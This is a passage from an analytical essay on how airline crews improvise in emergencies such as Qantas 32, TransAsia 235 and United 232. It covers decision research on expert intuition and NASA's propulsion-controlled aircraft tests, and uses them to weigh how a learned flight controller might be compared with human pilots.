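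Luck played a large part in what happened after touchdown. The water was 41 °F (5 °C), cold enough that shock can lead to drowning within five minutes. The NTSB credited the survival of everyone aboard partly to good visibility, calm water and nearby ferries, which picked them all up within 20 minutes. The aircraft also happened to carry extra equipment for long flights over water, which the rules did not require on that route. Rosenkrans (2010) reported in *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)* that the investigators shared the public's sense that the circumstances had been "fortuitous". Although the extra equipment was there purely by chance, Sullenberger could see the weather and the river when he chose to land there.

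### Four smaller departures from the book

Sometimes adapting a procedure only means changing a speed or a setting. On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet, and the escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft. The captain found that the aircraft became harder to control if he extended the flaps past setting 5 or flew slower than 170 knots. He landed at that speed and setting to keep better control, although a fast landing with little flap uses more runway.

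The captain of Southwest Airlines flight 1380, Tammie Jo Shults, made a similar choice on 17 April 2018. A fan blade had broken in the left engine of her 737, and pieces of the engine's casing struck the wing and broke a cabin window, fatally injuring a passenger. The checklist for landing on one engine called for flaps 15. The controls felt heavy, so Shults chose flaps 5, for which the airline's handbook gave no single-engine speed. She added 20 knots to the 160 listed for flaps 15 and flew the approach at 180. In their summary, Sarter and colleagues mistakenly attribute this decision to Air Transat 236, which by their own account landed without flaps after a long glide to the Azores.

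Air France flight 066, an Airbus A380, was four hours out of Paris on 30 September 2017 when its outer right engine lost its fan and air intake. The flight computer calculated that the aircraft could hold its speed at about 34,600 feet on the other three engines, but the aircraft kept slowing down. The calculation presumably assumed a stopped but intact engine, and the damaged one would have caused more drag. The captain descended in steps, checking at each level whether the speed held. It held at 29,000 feet, and he continued to 27,000 to avoid running the remaining engines too hard.

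The crew of TACA flight 110 changed their own plan with perhaps a minute of flight left. On 24 May 1988, rain and hail stopped both engines of their 737 near New Orleans, and the captain lined up to ditch in a canal. At about 1,500 feet, the first officer noticed a grass levee beside it. The levee was narrower and shorter than the canal, but it was dry land, so they switched to it. The captain flew the aircraft partly sideways to lose speed, a manoeuvre airline pilots hardly ever used in a jet. All 45 people on board survived, and the landing did no further damage.

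### Telling sound adaptation from a lucky violation

A good outcome does not prove that breaking a rule was right, because the crew may have been lucky. The best evidence is a reason the crew gave before they knew the outcome. Investigators normally look for it on the cockpit voice recorder, but the one on Qantas 32 kept only the last two hours. One engine would not shut down after landing, so the recorder stayed powered and recorded over the initial failure and all 50 minutes of checklists. Much of the evidence for the crew's reasoning therefore comes from their memories, checked against the aircraft's computer logs.

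The reason for departing from a procedure should also identify the procedure's false assumption. The dual-engine-failure checklist used on US Airways 1549 was written for a higher altitude, and the fuel transfer procedure on Qantas 32 required intact tanks and pipes. "The checklist was too long" would be a weaker reason, because a crew could use it to justify skipping anything.

A step is also easier to defend if the crew could undo it. The Air France captain could stop descending as soon as his speed held, and de Crespigny tested his controls while he was still high enough to recover. Sullenberger could not undo his decision, so the case for it depends on comparing his options, as the NTSB did with its simulator runs.

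By these standards, some famous rescues contain lucky violations. After losing its roof, Aloha 243 descended at 280 to 290 knots with its speedbrakes out, and the airframe held. The NTSB found that the crew had not considered the checklist, which called for limiting speed if the structure was in doubt. Thirty years later, Shults felt her damaged 737 vibrating and slowed it from 272 to 232 knots during the descent. Her checklist had a similar note about limiting speed. It also called for speedbrakes, but the crew skipped that step to spare the airframe more stress. Sarter and colleagues list both slowing down and skipping the speedbrakes as adaptations, though only skipping the speedbrakes departed from the checklist as a whole.

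American Airlines flight 1400, another of the 14 cases, had an engine fire after leaving St Louis in 2007. The crew interrupted the emergency checklist for less important tasks, and the NTSB found that this had prolonged the fire. Later, they broke off their first landing because the nose wheel had not come down, and the NTSB praised that decision. All 143 people on board were unhurt.

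## How often crews fail, and what that does to the comparison

Sarter and colleagues chose 14 flights that had ended better than expected, so their study gives no success rate. Fourteen rescues would mean crews are very good at improvising if they had faced 20 such emergencies, but poor at it if they had faced 500, and the list of rescues would look the same in either case.

Rescues alone can't show which qualities helped, either. Many of the pilots had a military background, and Sarter and colleagues think this may have helped them stay calm, though they say more accidents would be needed to establish it. Those accidents would have to include losses as well as rescues. Suppose six in ten of the captains who saved their aircraft had flown in the military, and so had six in ten of those who lost theirs after similar failures. We would then have no reason to credit military training.

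On half of the 14 flights, extra pilots who happened to be on board helped the crew. Most airline flights have only two pilots, so measuring an AI controller against these crews means comparing it with unusually large and experienced crews that also had some luck. Suppose that after a certain failure, three crews in ten would land safely, and a controller would do so five times in ten. The controller would save more flights, even though its 50% success rate would look poor next to a famous rescue by one of those three crews.

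Accident statistics have the opposite bias. *Learning from what goes well*, a NASA presentation (Barshi, 2023), contrasts the malfunctions that pilots routinely manage with the figure that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 per cent of accidents. That figure leaves out every flight that pilots kept safe, so it does not measure how often they fail. It could even rise as pilots improved. If they contained more mechanical faults, there would be fewer purely mechanical accidents, and human error would play a part in a larger share of the remaining accidents.

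### Five flights that lost engine power

Sarter and colleagues made one comparison that includes bad outcomes. They took three of their 14 flights and added two on which many people died. All five aircraft had lost thrust from both engines.

TACA 110, a 737, landed on a levee, and Air Transat 236, an Airbus A330, glided to the Azores. On SAS 751, an MD-81, ice stopped both engines soon after take-off from Stockholm in 1991. A third pilot ran checklists and gave directions, and the captain used treetops to slow the descent before the aircraft hit the ground.

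Both fatal flights were on the ATR 72, a propeller airliner. Tuninter 1153 was flying from Italy to Tunisia on 6 August 2005. Its fuel gauges were designed for the smaller ATR 42 and showed plenty of fuel when the tanks were empty. The crew tried repeatedly to restart the engines, glided for 16 minutes and ditched 23 nautical miles from Palermo airport. TransAsia 235 crashed into a river in Taipei in 2015.

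| Flight | Height when power was lost (feet) | Pilots | Captain's flying hours | Communication within the crew | Communication with controllers | Panic or confusion | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 | 16,500 | 3 | 13,410 | Good | Good | No | 0 of 45 |
| Air Transat 236 | 39,000 and 33,000 | 2 | 16,800 | Good | Good | No | 0 of 306 |
| SAS 751 | About 3,000 | 3 | 8,020 | Good | Good | No | 0 of 129 |
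| Tuninter 1153 | 23,000 and 22,000 | 2 | 7,182 | Good | Poor | Panic | 16 of 39 |
| TransAsia 235 | About 1,500 | 2 and an observer | 4,914 | Insufficient | Late | Confusion | 43 of 58 |

The researchers conclude that good communication and calm distinguished the better flights. They write that crew communication was poor on both fatal flights, but their table rates it as good on one of them, Tuninter 1153. That crew had trouble communicating with a controller, whose limited English forced them to repeat requests.

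Other differences match the outcomes just as well as calm does. The three captains on the better flights had more flying hours than the other two, and all three aircraft were jets. With so few flights, some matches are likely to be accidental. There are ten ways to pick three flights out of five, so a feature that has nothing to do with survival but is present on three of the flights has one chance in ten of falling on exactly the three good ones. The researchers compared seven features. If each were split three to two and all were independent, the chance of at least one perfect match by luck would be:

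1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

The researchers also already knew how each flight had ended when they judged whether its pilots were confused. A hopeless position may have caused the confusion, rather than the other way around. Sorting flights by outcome also counts Air Transat 236 as a success, although its crew had helped to empty the tanks by transferring fuel.

Five flights are enough, though, to show that neither height nor a third pilot guarantees survival. People died on Tuninter 1153, which had more than seven times as much height as SAS 751, and on TransAsia 235, which had a third pilot in the cockpit.

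### TransAsia 235: the wrong engine

TransAsia 235 does not really belong in this group, because only one side of the aircraft had a fault. On 4 February 2015 it was climbing through 1,200 feet when its right propeller feathered, turning its blades edge-on to the air. Propellers should do this after an engine failure, to reduce drag. *TransAsia Airways Flight GE235* (2016), the report by Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council, attributes the feathering to a fault in the automatic feathering system, where bad solder joints had probably interrupted a signal. The system also raised the left engine's power, as it should, and a cockpit display showed the procedure for a right engine failure.

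| Seconds after the propeller began to feather | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 | The captain, who was flying, disconnected the autopilot |
| 5 | He said he would pull back the left engine's throttle; the other pilot told him to wait and cross-check, but the lever had already moved |
| About 30 | He pulled it back further; the other pilot confirmed that the right engine was the problem, and the captain said "okay" but left the lever where it was |
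| 31 | The aircraft reached its highest point, 1,630 feet, and a stall warning followed |
| 46 | The captain had cut off the left engine's fuel |
| 57 | The other pilot declared an emergency |
| 87 | The other pilot said that both sides were lost |

The crew tried to restart the left engine, but the aircraft stalled too low to recover. The Aviation Safety Council judged that the crew could have prevented the accident without improvising, by stabilising the aircraft, identifying the faulty side and following the procedure. The captain's training records showed continuing difficulty with engine failures at take-off, which the airline had not dealt with. He was still fully qualified to fly passengers, so an accurate account of what crews can do has to include him.

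His early reputation also shows how unreliable stories of rescue can be. Chen and Jiang report in *Pilot in crashed TransAsia flight shut down plane's only working engine* that he was at first seen as a hero for steering away from buildings. Then investigators published the cockpit recording, in which he said, eight seconds before the crash, that he had pulled back the wrong throttle. Without the flight recorders, the crash could have been remembered as a case of skilled improvisation.

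### Known emergencies in unfamiliar form

One weak captain is poor evidence about pilots in general. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when they first faced emergencies presented just as they had practised them. When the same emergencies were then presented in ways that differed from training, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

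The emergencies were a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* lists the performance measures, including response time, height lost, pitch attitude, errors and the percentage of successful recoveries. When the event surprised the pilots, they took longer to respond and carried out the procedures less correctly.

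The perfect score on the familiar emergency can't rule out a failure rate of a few per cent, which would be enormous for a flight-control system. If each pilot counts as one trial and 15 per cent of all 747 pilots would get a familiar emergency wrong, a sample of 18 would still contain no failures about one time in 20, since 0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05.

The drop in performance is more informative. These pilots knew the failures and the remedies, and only the presentation was new. In machine-learning terms, they performed worse when the researchers moved them slightly out of distribution. An unprecedented failure would move them much further. People therefore share this weakness with learned controllers, and a controller isn't inferior to a pilot just because it does worse on unfamiliar failures. The comparison depends on how much performance each loses and whether it recovers in time. Casner's remedy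 was to vary the drills and sometimes surprise pilots.

Even a small surprise can make pilots perform worse. PsyPost (2018) describes an experiment in which Annemarie Landman and her colleagues told pilots that their simulated aircraft would stall at a certain landmark. When it instead stalled about five seconds earlier, while the researchers were distracting them by asking how sick they felt, the pilots followed the recovery procedure less well.

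Researchers distinguish two possible reactions here. *Startle* is an involuntary reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a bang. *Surprise* is the reaction to a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. It can occur without a loud stimulus, for example when an expected signal fails to appear.

According to Sarter and colleagues, the startle reflex usually disrupts movement for 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and at most about 1.5. Its effects on thinking can last 30 seconds, and sometimes 60. Attention narrows to the source of the alarm, and people misjudge how much time is passing. Surprise has similar effects, but it usually lasts longer than the reflex and often also causes confusion and makes procedures hard to remember.

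In one experiment they cite, startled pilots took about five seconds longer on average to break off a landing, whatever their age or experience. A study for EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, warns that pilots may also drop a well-learned procedure for the first idea that comes to mind. The TransAsia captain named the wrong engine within five seconds, which fits this, although Sarter and colleagues suggest startle or surprise only as a possible cause. Investigators have also named these reactions as likely contributors to the crash of Air France 447 in 2009.

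### Adaptations on ordinary flights

Laboratory tests and crashes alone make pilots seem worse than they are, because on most flights pilots adjust to weather, traffic and small faults, and nobody investigates. MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation, examined runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. It found that people often take for granted the quick action that averts an accident. At Austin, Texas, on 4 February 2023, such action by an arriving crew narrowly averted a possible catastrophe.

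Counts of these adaptations need careful reading. Sarter and colleagues report that 42 per cent of American Airlines flights met conditions that required pilots to adapt standard rules or procedures. The airline's own figure is a share of recorded behaviours, not flights. For American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021), trained observers sat in the cockpit on 100 flights and recorded 2,052 examples of useful behaviour. They linked 42 per cent of these examples to an outside pressure, most often weather or air traffic control.

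That is nearly nine such examples per flight, so the share of flights with at least one was probably well above 42 per cent. But many were modest. The most common example was telling the other pilot that new information fitted the existing plan, which is good practice but hardly an adaptation. In an early check, four observers classified the same two flight reports, and all four agreed on the type of behaviour only 27 per cent of the time. The airline later wrote a codebook and trained new observers, which improved consistency. The observers were also looking for what went well, so American Airlines cannot derive a success rate from their notes.

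Sarter and colleagues also cite a finding that only 12 per cent of flights exactly follow the path and altitudes of a published satellite-navigation arrival route. Controllers ask for many of the changes, so the figure measures how often plans change more than how well pilots improvise.

Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA, took the estimate that pilots manage malfunctions on a fifth of flights and applied it to 266 million jet flights worldwide between 2007 and 2016. He arrived at nearly 49 million interventions, or 157,000 for every accident involving human error, according to Embry-Riddle, an American aviation university.

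Not all of those interventions prevented a crash. If one in 1,000 did, pilots prevented 157 accidents for each one that human error contributed to. If only one in a million did, they prevented about one for every six that it contributed to. Nobody knows the true proportion, because we can't observe what would have happened if the pilots had done nothing. Holbrook's estimate also extends findings from one American safety programme to airlines everywhere. Software might have done equally well on faults that a checklist fixes.

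In *The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations*, Billman, Hobbs and colleagues instead survey pilots about their work. A survey can cover events that no observer saw, but it relies on pilots' memories and opinions of themselves.

### Ordinary crews as the standard

A fair test would give the same failure, without warning, to a random sample of working crews and to the controller, and compare the full range of results. Some experiments have done the human part of this test. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which Gillen put 40 captains and their first officers through the same two simulator scenarios, one at low altitude and one at high.

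In *The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events*, Martin, Murray and Bates had 18 qualified pilots fly the same exercise of two instrument approaches. New Zealand's aviation safety magazine, Vector (2017), reports that five pilots responded well to the startling event and seven reacted very late or flew dangerously, which leaves six somewhere in between. Saying that a controller "beats human pilots" would mean very little here without specifying which of these pilots it beat.

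The variation in outcomes matters as well as the average. Copies of one controller, given the same inputs, will usually make the same mistake, while crews may respond differently to the same failure. A controller could match the crews' average by handling half of all failures perfectly and the other half disastrously. Every aircraft in the fleet would then have the same weaknesses until engineers found and corrected them, though one correction could also fix the whole fleet.

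Simulators have their own bias. David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, points out in Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* that pilots may respond very differently in a simulator and in a real event. Real cases that could correct for this will be hard to collect. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) expect surprise events to become rarer and less alike as automation improves, which would leave even fewer comparable flights to learn from.

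For United 232, the simulator trials give a rough baseline. A controller that reached the runway under control in half its attempts would have outperformed the pilots in those trials, despite losing the aircraft in the other half.

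## What makes improvisation possible, according to decision research

To judge whether a controller could improvise, engineers first need a description of what people do when they improvise. The most developed one comes from naturalistic decision research, the study of experienced people making real decisions at work. Earlier researchers had mostly given laboratory volunteers a set of options and compared their choices with the mathematically best one. Gary Klein, an American psychologist who helped found naturalistic decision research, recalls that by 1989 it was fairly clear how people did not make decisions, but much less clear what they did instead (Klein, 2008). The US Navy became interested in the field after one of its cruisers mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker in 1988 and shot it down.

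### What fire commanders said they did

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 American fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from start to finish without interruption. The interviewer then made a timeline and went back over each point where the officer could have acted differently, asking what they had noticed and what else they might have done. Many officers could think of no alternative, so the researchers asked what a foolish novice might have tried. A moment could therefore count as a decision even if the officer had not felt they had a choice.

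The researchers found 156 decision points in 32 incidents, and the officers made 78% of these decisions in under a minute. The table lists one fire separately from the rest, at an oil pumping station, which took almost a week to contain and was beyond the local commanders' experience.

| How the officer decided | Other incidents | Pumping station | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and its usual response | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) | 127 (81%) |
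| Compared two or more options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) | 18 (12%) |
| Constructed a new response | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) | 11 (7%) |

The pumping station case is the closest in these data to an unprecedented failure. Even there, officers handled nearly half of the decisions by recognition, but they compared options or constructed new ones far more often than elsewhere in the data. Inexperience may not be the only reason, because they usually made these decisions in groups, sometimes over several hours, and people who have to discuss a decision may compare options more.

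The researchers studied how officers decided and did not grade the decisions, so the 81% is not a success rate. They also relied on the officers' memories, inferred some of the answers themselves, and never formally measured whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

### The recognition-primed decision

Klein's name for the usual pattern is the *recognition-primed decision*. An expert recognises a familiar kind of situation, thinks of the action that normally goes with it and, if there is time, imagines carrying it out. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, describes three variants:

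- The expert recognises the situation and does the obvious thing.
- The expert first imagines the action in this particular situation, to look for problems. At one car crash, the standard method was to cut the driver out with a hydraulic tool. The officer noticed that the roof supports had already broken, imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, went through it again in his head, and then ordered his crew to do it.
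- The expert imagines the action, finds a flaw, and either changes the action or goes on to the next most typical one.

An officer used the third variant to rescue a barely conscious woman who was hanging from the supports of a highway sign. He thought of two standard rescue harnesses but rejected both because they fasten at the front and she was face down. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind. He considered all three in less than a minute. But the belt was sized to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised afterwards that a plain rope would have been better. Taking the first option that seems workable saves time, but it can mean missing a better one.

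The model predicts that an expert's first idea will usually be good enough. Klein and three colleagues tested this on chess players in 1995 and found that the first moves the players thought of were much better than chance. Other researchers later replicated the result. Chess is an easier test than a damaged aircraft, though, because the pieces always move the same way.

### When nothing matches

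An expert who recognises a situation also expects certain things to happen next, and can notice if they don't. In one house fire, an officer sprayed water at what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot and was strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement, beneath them. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water did not fit together.

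That officer could leave without understanding the fire, but pilots can't leave the aircraft. The nearest equivalent is to stay at a safe height and gain time. They then have to build and test an explanation of the problem, which is what Rasmussen described as the knowledge-based level. Klein later added diagnosis to the model as a separate function.

An explanation can be coherent and still be wrong. Klein discusses a Libyan airliner that strayed into airspace under Israeli control in 1973. An Israeli general was at first willing to believe it was off course, but then it seemed to prepare to land before turning away to the west. The general tried to imagine why an innocent pilot would do this and could not, so he decided to force the aircraft down. It was a passenger flight that had got lost, and more than 100 people died. Klein writes that it is hard to specify a better decision strategy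 even in retrospect. But the general treated his failure to think of an innocent reason as evidence that there was none. Pilots who can think of only one cause for a set of warnings risk the same error, unless they check that cause against how the aircraft behaves.

Judith Orasanu and Ute Fischer, psychologists who studied airline crews, sorted cockpit decisions by how clear the problem is and what responses are available. Some problems have one prescribed response, such as stopping the take-off. Others require a choice between known options, such as two diversion airports. In the hardest cases, the crew has to invent a response and may not yet know what is wrong. They say a crew also has to judge early how much time it has, because it can investigate an unclear problem only if the aircraft will stay in the air long enough.

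### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, worked with Klein to find out where they disagreed about experts, and they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must be predictable enough for its cues to be informative, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

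Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and identified the cues the nurses were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

Feeling certain is not one of the conditions. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure afterwards. The captain of TransAsia 235, who named the wrong engine within five seconds, may have felt sure too.

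A damaged aircraft often meets the first condition but not the second. The DC-10 over Iowa obeyed ordinary physics, so the same throttle movement would have had much the same effect each time. But its crew had never practised controlling the aircraft with the throttles, and each effect came so late that they might already have made another correction, which made it hard to learn which action had caused it.

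Experience is a better guide to the parts of the job that the failure did not affect. De Crespigny had flared on landing throughout his career, and checking the controls on Qantas 32 gave him some evidence that the aircraft would respond as usual.

### Research on improvisation itself

The fire study does little to explain the 7% of decisions for which officers constructed something new. In *What Does Creativity Mean in Safety-Critical Environments?*, Bourgeois-Bougrine (2020) draws on the psychology of creativity to explain them. She distinguishes improvisation, which people resort to when they lack time, from *bricolage*, making do with what is at hand when they lack resources. Pilots in a failing aircraft usually lack both. She also distinguishes intuition, in which a cue brings back something stored in memory, from insight, a sudden understanding of how to solve a problem.

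Knowledge provides the material for new ideas but can also block them. When two concepts are very strongly linked in someone's memory, the person has more difficulty connecting either one with anything else. This difficulty is called fixation. For example, pilots normally use both throttles together to control speed, and a pilot has to set that habit aside to steer with them.

Bourgeois-Bougrine quotes Al Haynes's account of United 232. The first step of the engine-failure checklist was to close the throttle, but the lever, which had always moved in the simulator, would not move. Haynes recalled that the crew then tried one thing after another, asking each other whether it would work and often getting the answer "beats me". He was certain they would not have made it without everybody's suggestions.

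She sees this as showing openness, risk-taking and a tolerance of ambiguity, three of the ten components in one model of creative potential. The evidence for that is thin, because she chose three events that people had managed successfully and identified the traits partly from what the survivors said later. Haynes had reduced the left engine's thrust before most of the discussion, so the group may have done more to refine the method than to discover it.

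Trotter, Salmon and Lenné, safety researchers in Australia, looked beyond the people in the cockpit. They applied Rasmussen's method for mapping the causes of accidents to improvisation. An analyst charts what helped or hindered the response at every level, from the equipment and the crew up to company managers and regulators. A chart of United 232 would include the airport's emergency drill a few weeks earlier and the titanium flaw that United's inspectors missed. It could show that a crew's success depended partly on decisions made years before by people who never knew about the flight, but not how much each decision mattered.

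### A proposal to train for it, and an experiment

In *Solving the brittleness problem* (2026), Frederik Mohrmann, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that airlines have trained pilots so heavily to follow procedures that crews cope badly when a situation is unclear. Under his proposal, "Airmanship 2.0", crews would reverse the usual assumption and start by supposing that they do not understand the situation. They would switch to a prescribed response once the situation proved clear. They would still use checklists, but would treat the result of each step as evidence about what was wrong.

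One of his cases is AirAsia flight 8501, an Airbus A320 that crashed in 2014. The unit that limits the rudder's movement had failed 23 times in the previous year because of a cracked solder joint. On the last flight, the fault warning appeared four times, and after the fourth the captain reset two flight computers with their circuit breakers. This disconnected the autopilot and removed some of the aircraft's protections. The aircraft rolled, stalled and crashed. Investigators suspected that the captain had got the idea for the reset from a repair on the ground. Airbus did not list the reset as permitted in flight.

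The captain improvised in that he left the procedure, but he was probably also relying on recognition. He knew the fault and a remedy for it, but the remedy had worked on a parked aircraft. Mohrmann thinks a crew trained in Mohrmann's method would have asked what the reset might do and whether the flight could continue with the fault. That is plausible, but analyzing a crash afterward cannot show that the training would have changed the outcome.

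In *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (2017, revised 2026), Mohrmann and Field report an experiment that came closer to a test. They gave 14 airline crews a confusing problem in a simulator. The oil in the right engine slowly overheated. Then, after a lightning strike, the left engine had only two settings, idle and nearly full power, unless the crew found an automatic mode that still controlled it. A storm was closing in on the departure airport, but the crews had enough fuel for several hours.

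Three crews had no special training, seven learned a six-step strategy, and four learned the strategy and also had a display of current risks. The first three steps were to stabilise the aircraft, deal with immediate threats, and make a short-term plan. The last three were to identify the situation, act, and plan further ahead, and crews were to repeat these as they learned more. Training consisted of a briefing document, a two-hour session, and a practice flight.

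Mohrmann scored each crew on 30 desirable decisions and actions, and an airline instructor checked the scores. The untrained crews and the crews with training alone both averaged 65%. The crews with the display averaged 74%, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Only one of the two simulator sites had the display, so something else about that site could also have raised the scores.

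Training did not produce the intended behaviour either. It was meant to get crews to spend more time on the later steps, but crews with training alone spent about three minutes longer on immediate threats than untrained crews did. Most crews remembered the strategy only partway through the flight, and some then went back over steps they had already taken.

The researchers also looked for links between behaviour and performance across all 14 crews. Crews that spent longer on short-term planning tended to manage their route worse, for example, and those that kept repeating the last three steps tended to manage it better. None of these links survived a correction for the number of comparisons, and a rough calculation shows why. The researchers had 43 measures of behaviour and five of performance, which makes 215 possible pairs. If behaviour had no effect at all, the usual 5% threshold would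 still produce:

215 × 0.05 ≈ 11 apparent links

They found 16, many of them different versions of the same measurement. The experiment therefore gives the strategy almost no support, but it involved too few crews and too little training to be strong evidence against it.

### What extra people add

An extra pilot can provide another pair of hands, as Dennis Fitch did on United 232, or leave the cockpit to look at the damage, as the second officer did on Qantas 32. Another pilot can also question an explanation that the person who proposed it no longer doubts. Mohrmann warns that airliners with a single pilot would lose this check, and estimates that the capacity in the cockpit to make sense of a problem would fall by at least half, though he did not measure this. The benefit of a second or third pilot also varies. On TransAsia 235, the other pilot's correct diagnosis made no difference because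 the captain did not act on it.

### A checklist of abilities

The research and the flights suggest that a crew needs six abilities when no procedure fits. For each ability, the table gives one supporting source and one action from a flight.

| Ability | Support from research | Action on a flight |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that expectations have failed | The fire officer who left the hot, quiet house | Air France 066: the captain saw that the aircraft was still slowing at a height where the computer had calculated it could hold its speed |
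| Probe safely and learn from the response | Rasmussen's account of testing plans in thought or on the system | Qantas 32: the captain slowed down at a safe height and tested the controls |
| Use a component for a purpose it was not built for | The ladder belt used as a rescue harness | United 232: the captain reduced thrust on one side to roll out of a turn |
| Revise the goal | An officer who stopped fighting a fire in order to search for residents | US Airways 1549: the captain gave up on reaching a runway and chose the river |
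| Spread work across people | Group decisions at the pumping station | SAS 751: a third pilot ran the checklists while the captain flew |
| Keep options open | The same officer's crews, who were still well placed to begin the search | Qantas 32: passengers stayed on board after landing, with cabin staff ready to open the slides |

The officer in the fourth and sixth rows found a fire in the laundry chute of an apartment building and sent hoses to the floors above it. His crews reported that the fire had already passed them, and then he saw smoke coming from under the roof. He called for more crews and switched to getting people out. Because his firefighters had gathered by the rear stairway, they could start the search quickly.

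Some rows have much weaker support than others. For instance, the pumping-station decisions show that people shared the work, but not that sharing it led to better decisions.

A machine would not have to do any of this the way people do. It could notice a failed expectation by comparing the aircraft's predicted and measured motion many times a second, without anything like an officer's unease. But doing one of these things well is little evidence that a machine can do the others. For example, a controller that detects a fault in milliseconds may have no way to decide that the runway is no longer the right goal.

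### The problem of hindsight

Someone who already knows that a flight ended well can almost always find these abilities in its crew. The crew of Japan Airlines 123 also steered with the engines, so they had at least the third ability, but almost everyone on board died. If the tail fin had stayed on, their actions might now be in the table. Mohrmann similarly argues that people tend to call a departure from procedure a merit if the flight lands safely, as Qantas 32 did, and an error if it crashes, as AirAsia 8501 did.

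Hindsight can also make an escape seem narrower than it was. Mohrmann writes that Qantas 32 was within thirty minutes of a fuel imbalance that would have caused a complete loss of control, but the simulator trials after the accident did not support this claim.

Researchers could gather better evidence by defining the items on the list before anyone looks at the flights. Assessors could then score cockpit recordings from both rescues and crashes, stopping each recording before the outcome becomes clear. If the scores predicted which aircraft landed safely, after allowing for damage and weather, the list would have some support. It would have more if crews' scores in one simulated failure predicted their results in a different one.

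An experiment would also need a measure of success separate from the abilities. In Mohrmann and Field's study, crews earned performance points for discussing the weather before diverting and for planning the approach. The researchers also counted planning ahead as desirable behaviour, so some link between performance and desirable behaviour was almost guaranteed. A cleaner measure would be whether the aircraft landed within its limits.

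Such an experiment would have to be much larger. Suppose half of untrained crews land safely after a certain failure, and training raises that to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% threshold, each group would need about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 90 crews

Software makes this kind of test easier. Engineers can run a controller through thousands of simulated failures, switch off one ability at a time and count how many more aircraft it loses.

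## Controllers designed for known kinds of damage

After United 232, the NTSB recommended research into backup flight controls with their own power source (Bull, Mah and colleagues, 1997, *Piloted Simulation Tests of Propulsion Control as Backup*). Engineers at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California tried using the engines as the backup. In the early 1990s they wrote software to do what pilots had failed to do in the NTSB's simulator trials, and called the result a *propulsion-controlled aircraft*, or PCA.

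### Thrust under computer control

The first test aircraft was an F-15 fighter. Its pilot turned two small wheels, one to set the angle of climb or descent and the other to set the bank. The computer compared each setting with the aircraft's measured motion. If the descent was too steep, it increased thrust equally on both engines, and if the bank was wrong, it increased thrust on one engine and reduced it on the other. It also measured how fast the flight path was changing, so it could ease off before the aircraft reached the commanded angle. Dennis Fitch had to judge for himself when to ease off, using two levers and with less than half an hour's practice.

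The second aircraft was an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, and its pilots used the ordinary autopilot knobs. A study by the manufacturer predicted what the software would do to the phugoid, the slow rise and fall that troubled flight 232. It put the damping ratio, written ζ, at 0.02 without the system and 0.55 with it. The fraction of a swing that remains after one full cycle is:

exp(−2πζ ÷ √(1 − ζ²))

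This gives 0.88 without the system and 0.016 with it, so after one cycle a 190-foot swing would shrink to about 168 feet if nobody intervened and to 3 feet under computer control.

Pilots using the throttles by hand did badly in both the F-15 and the MD-11. *Development and Flight Evaluation of an Emergency Digital Flight Control System* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1996) reports that two people new to the task each made five unsafe landings in a row in the F-15 simulator before they improved. The real F-15 was even harder to control. None of the guest pilots managed a successful approach by hand, and the project's own pilot concluded after long practice that a safe runway landing was virtually impossible. On the MD-11, only one of four low approaches by hand might have led to a landing.

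The computer-controlled landings went much better. The MD-11 figures come from *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997).

| Landing | Who steered | Sink rate at touchdown (feet per second) | Distance from centreline | Use of the normal controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-15, first, 1993 | Pilot, with the wheels | 8 | 6 feet | Pilot raised the nose at touchdown |
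| F-15, second, 1993 | Pilot, with the wheels | 8 | 6 feet | Pilot raised the nose just before touchdown |
| MD-11, first, 1995 | Pilot, with the knobs | 4.5 | 25 feet | Safety pilot raised the nose slightly at about 30 feet |
| MD-11, second, 1995 | Pilot, with the knobs | 4 | On it | None |
| MD-11, third, 1995 | Software, following the runway's radio beam | 1 | On it | None |
| MD-11, fourth, 1995 | Software, following the runway's radio beam | 5 | 1 foot | None |

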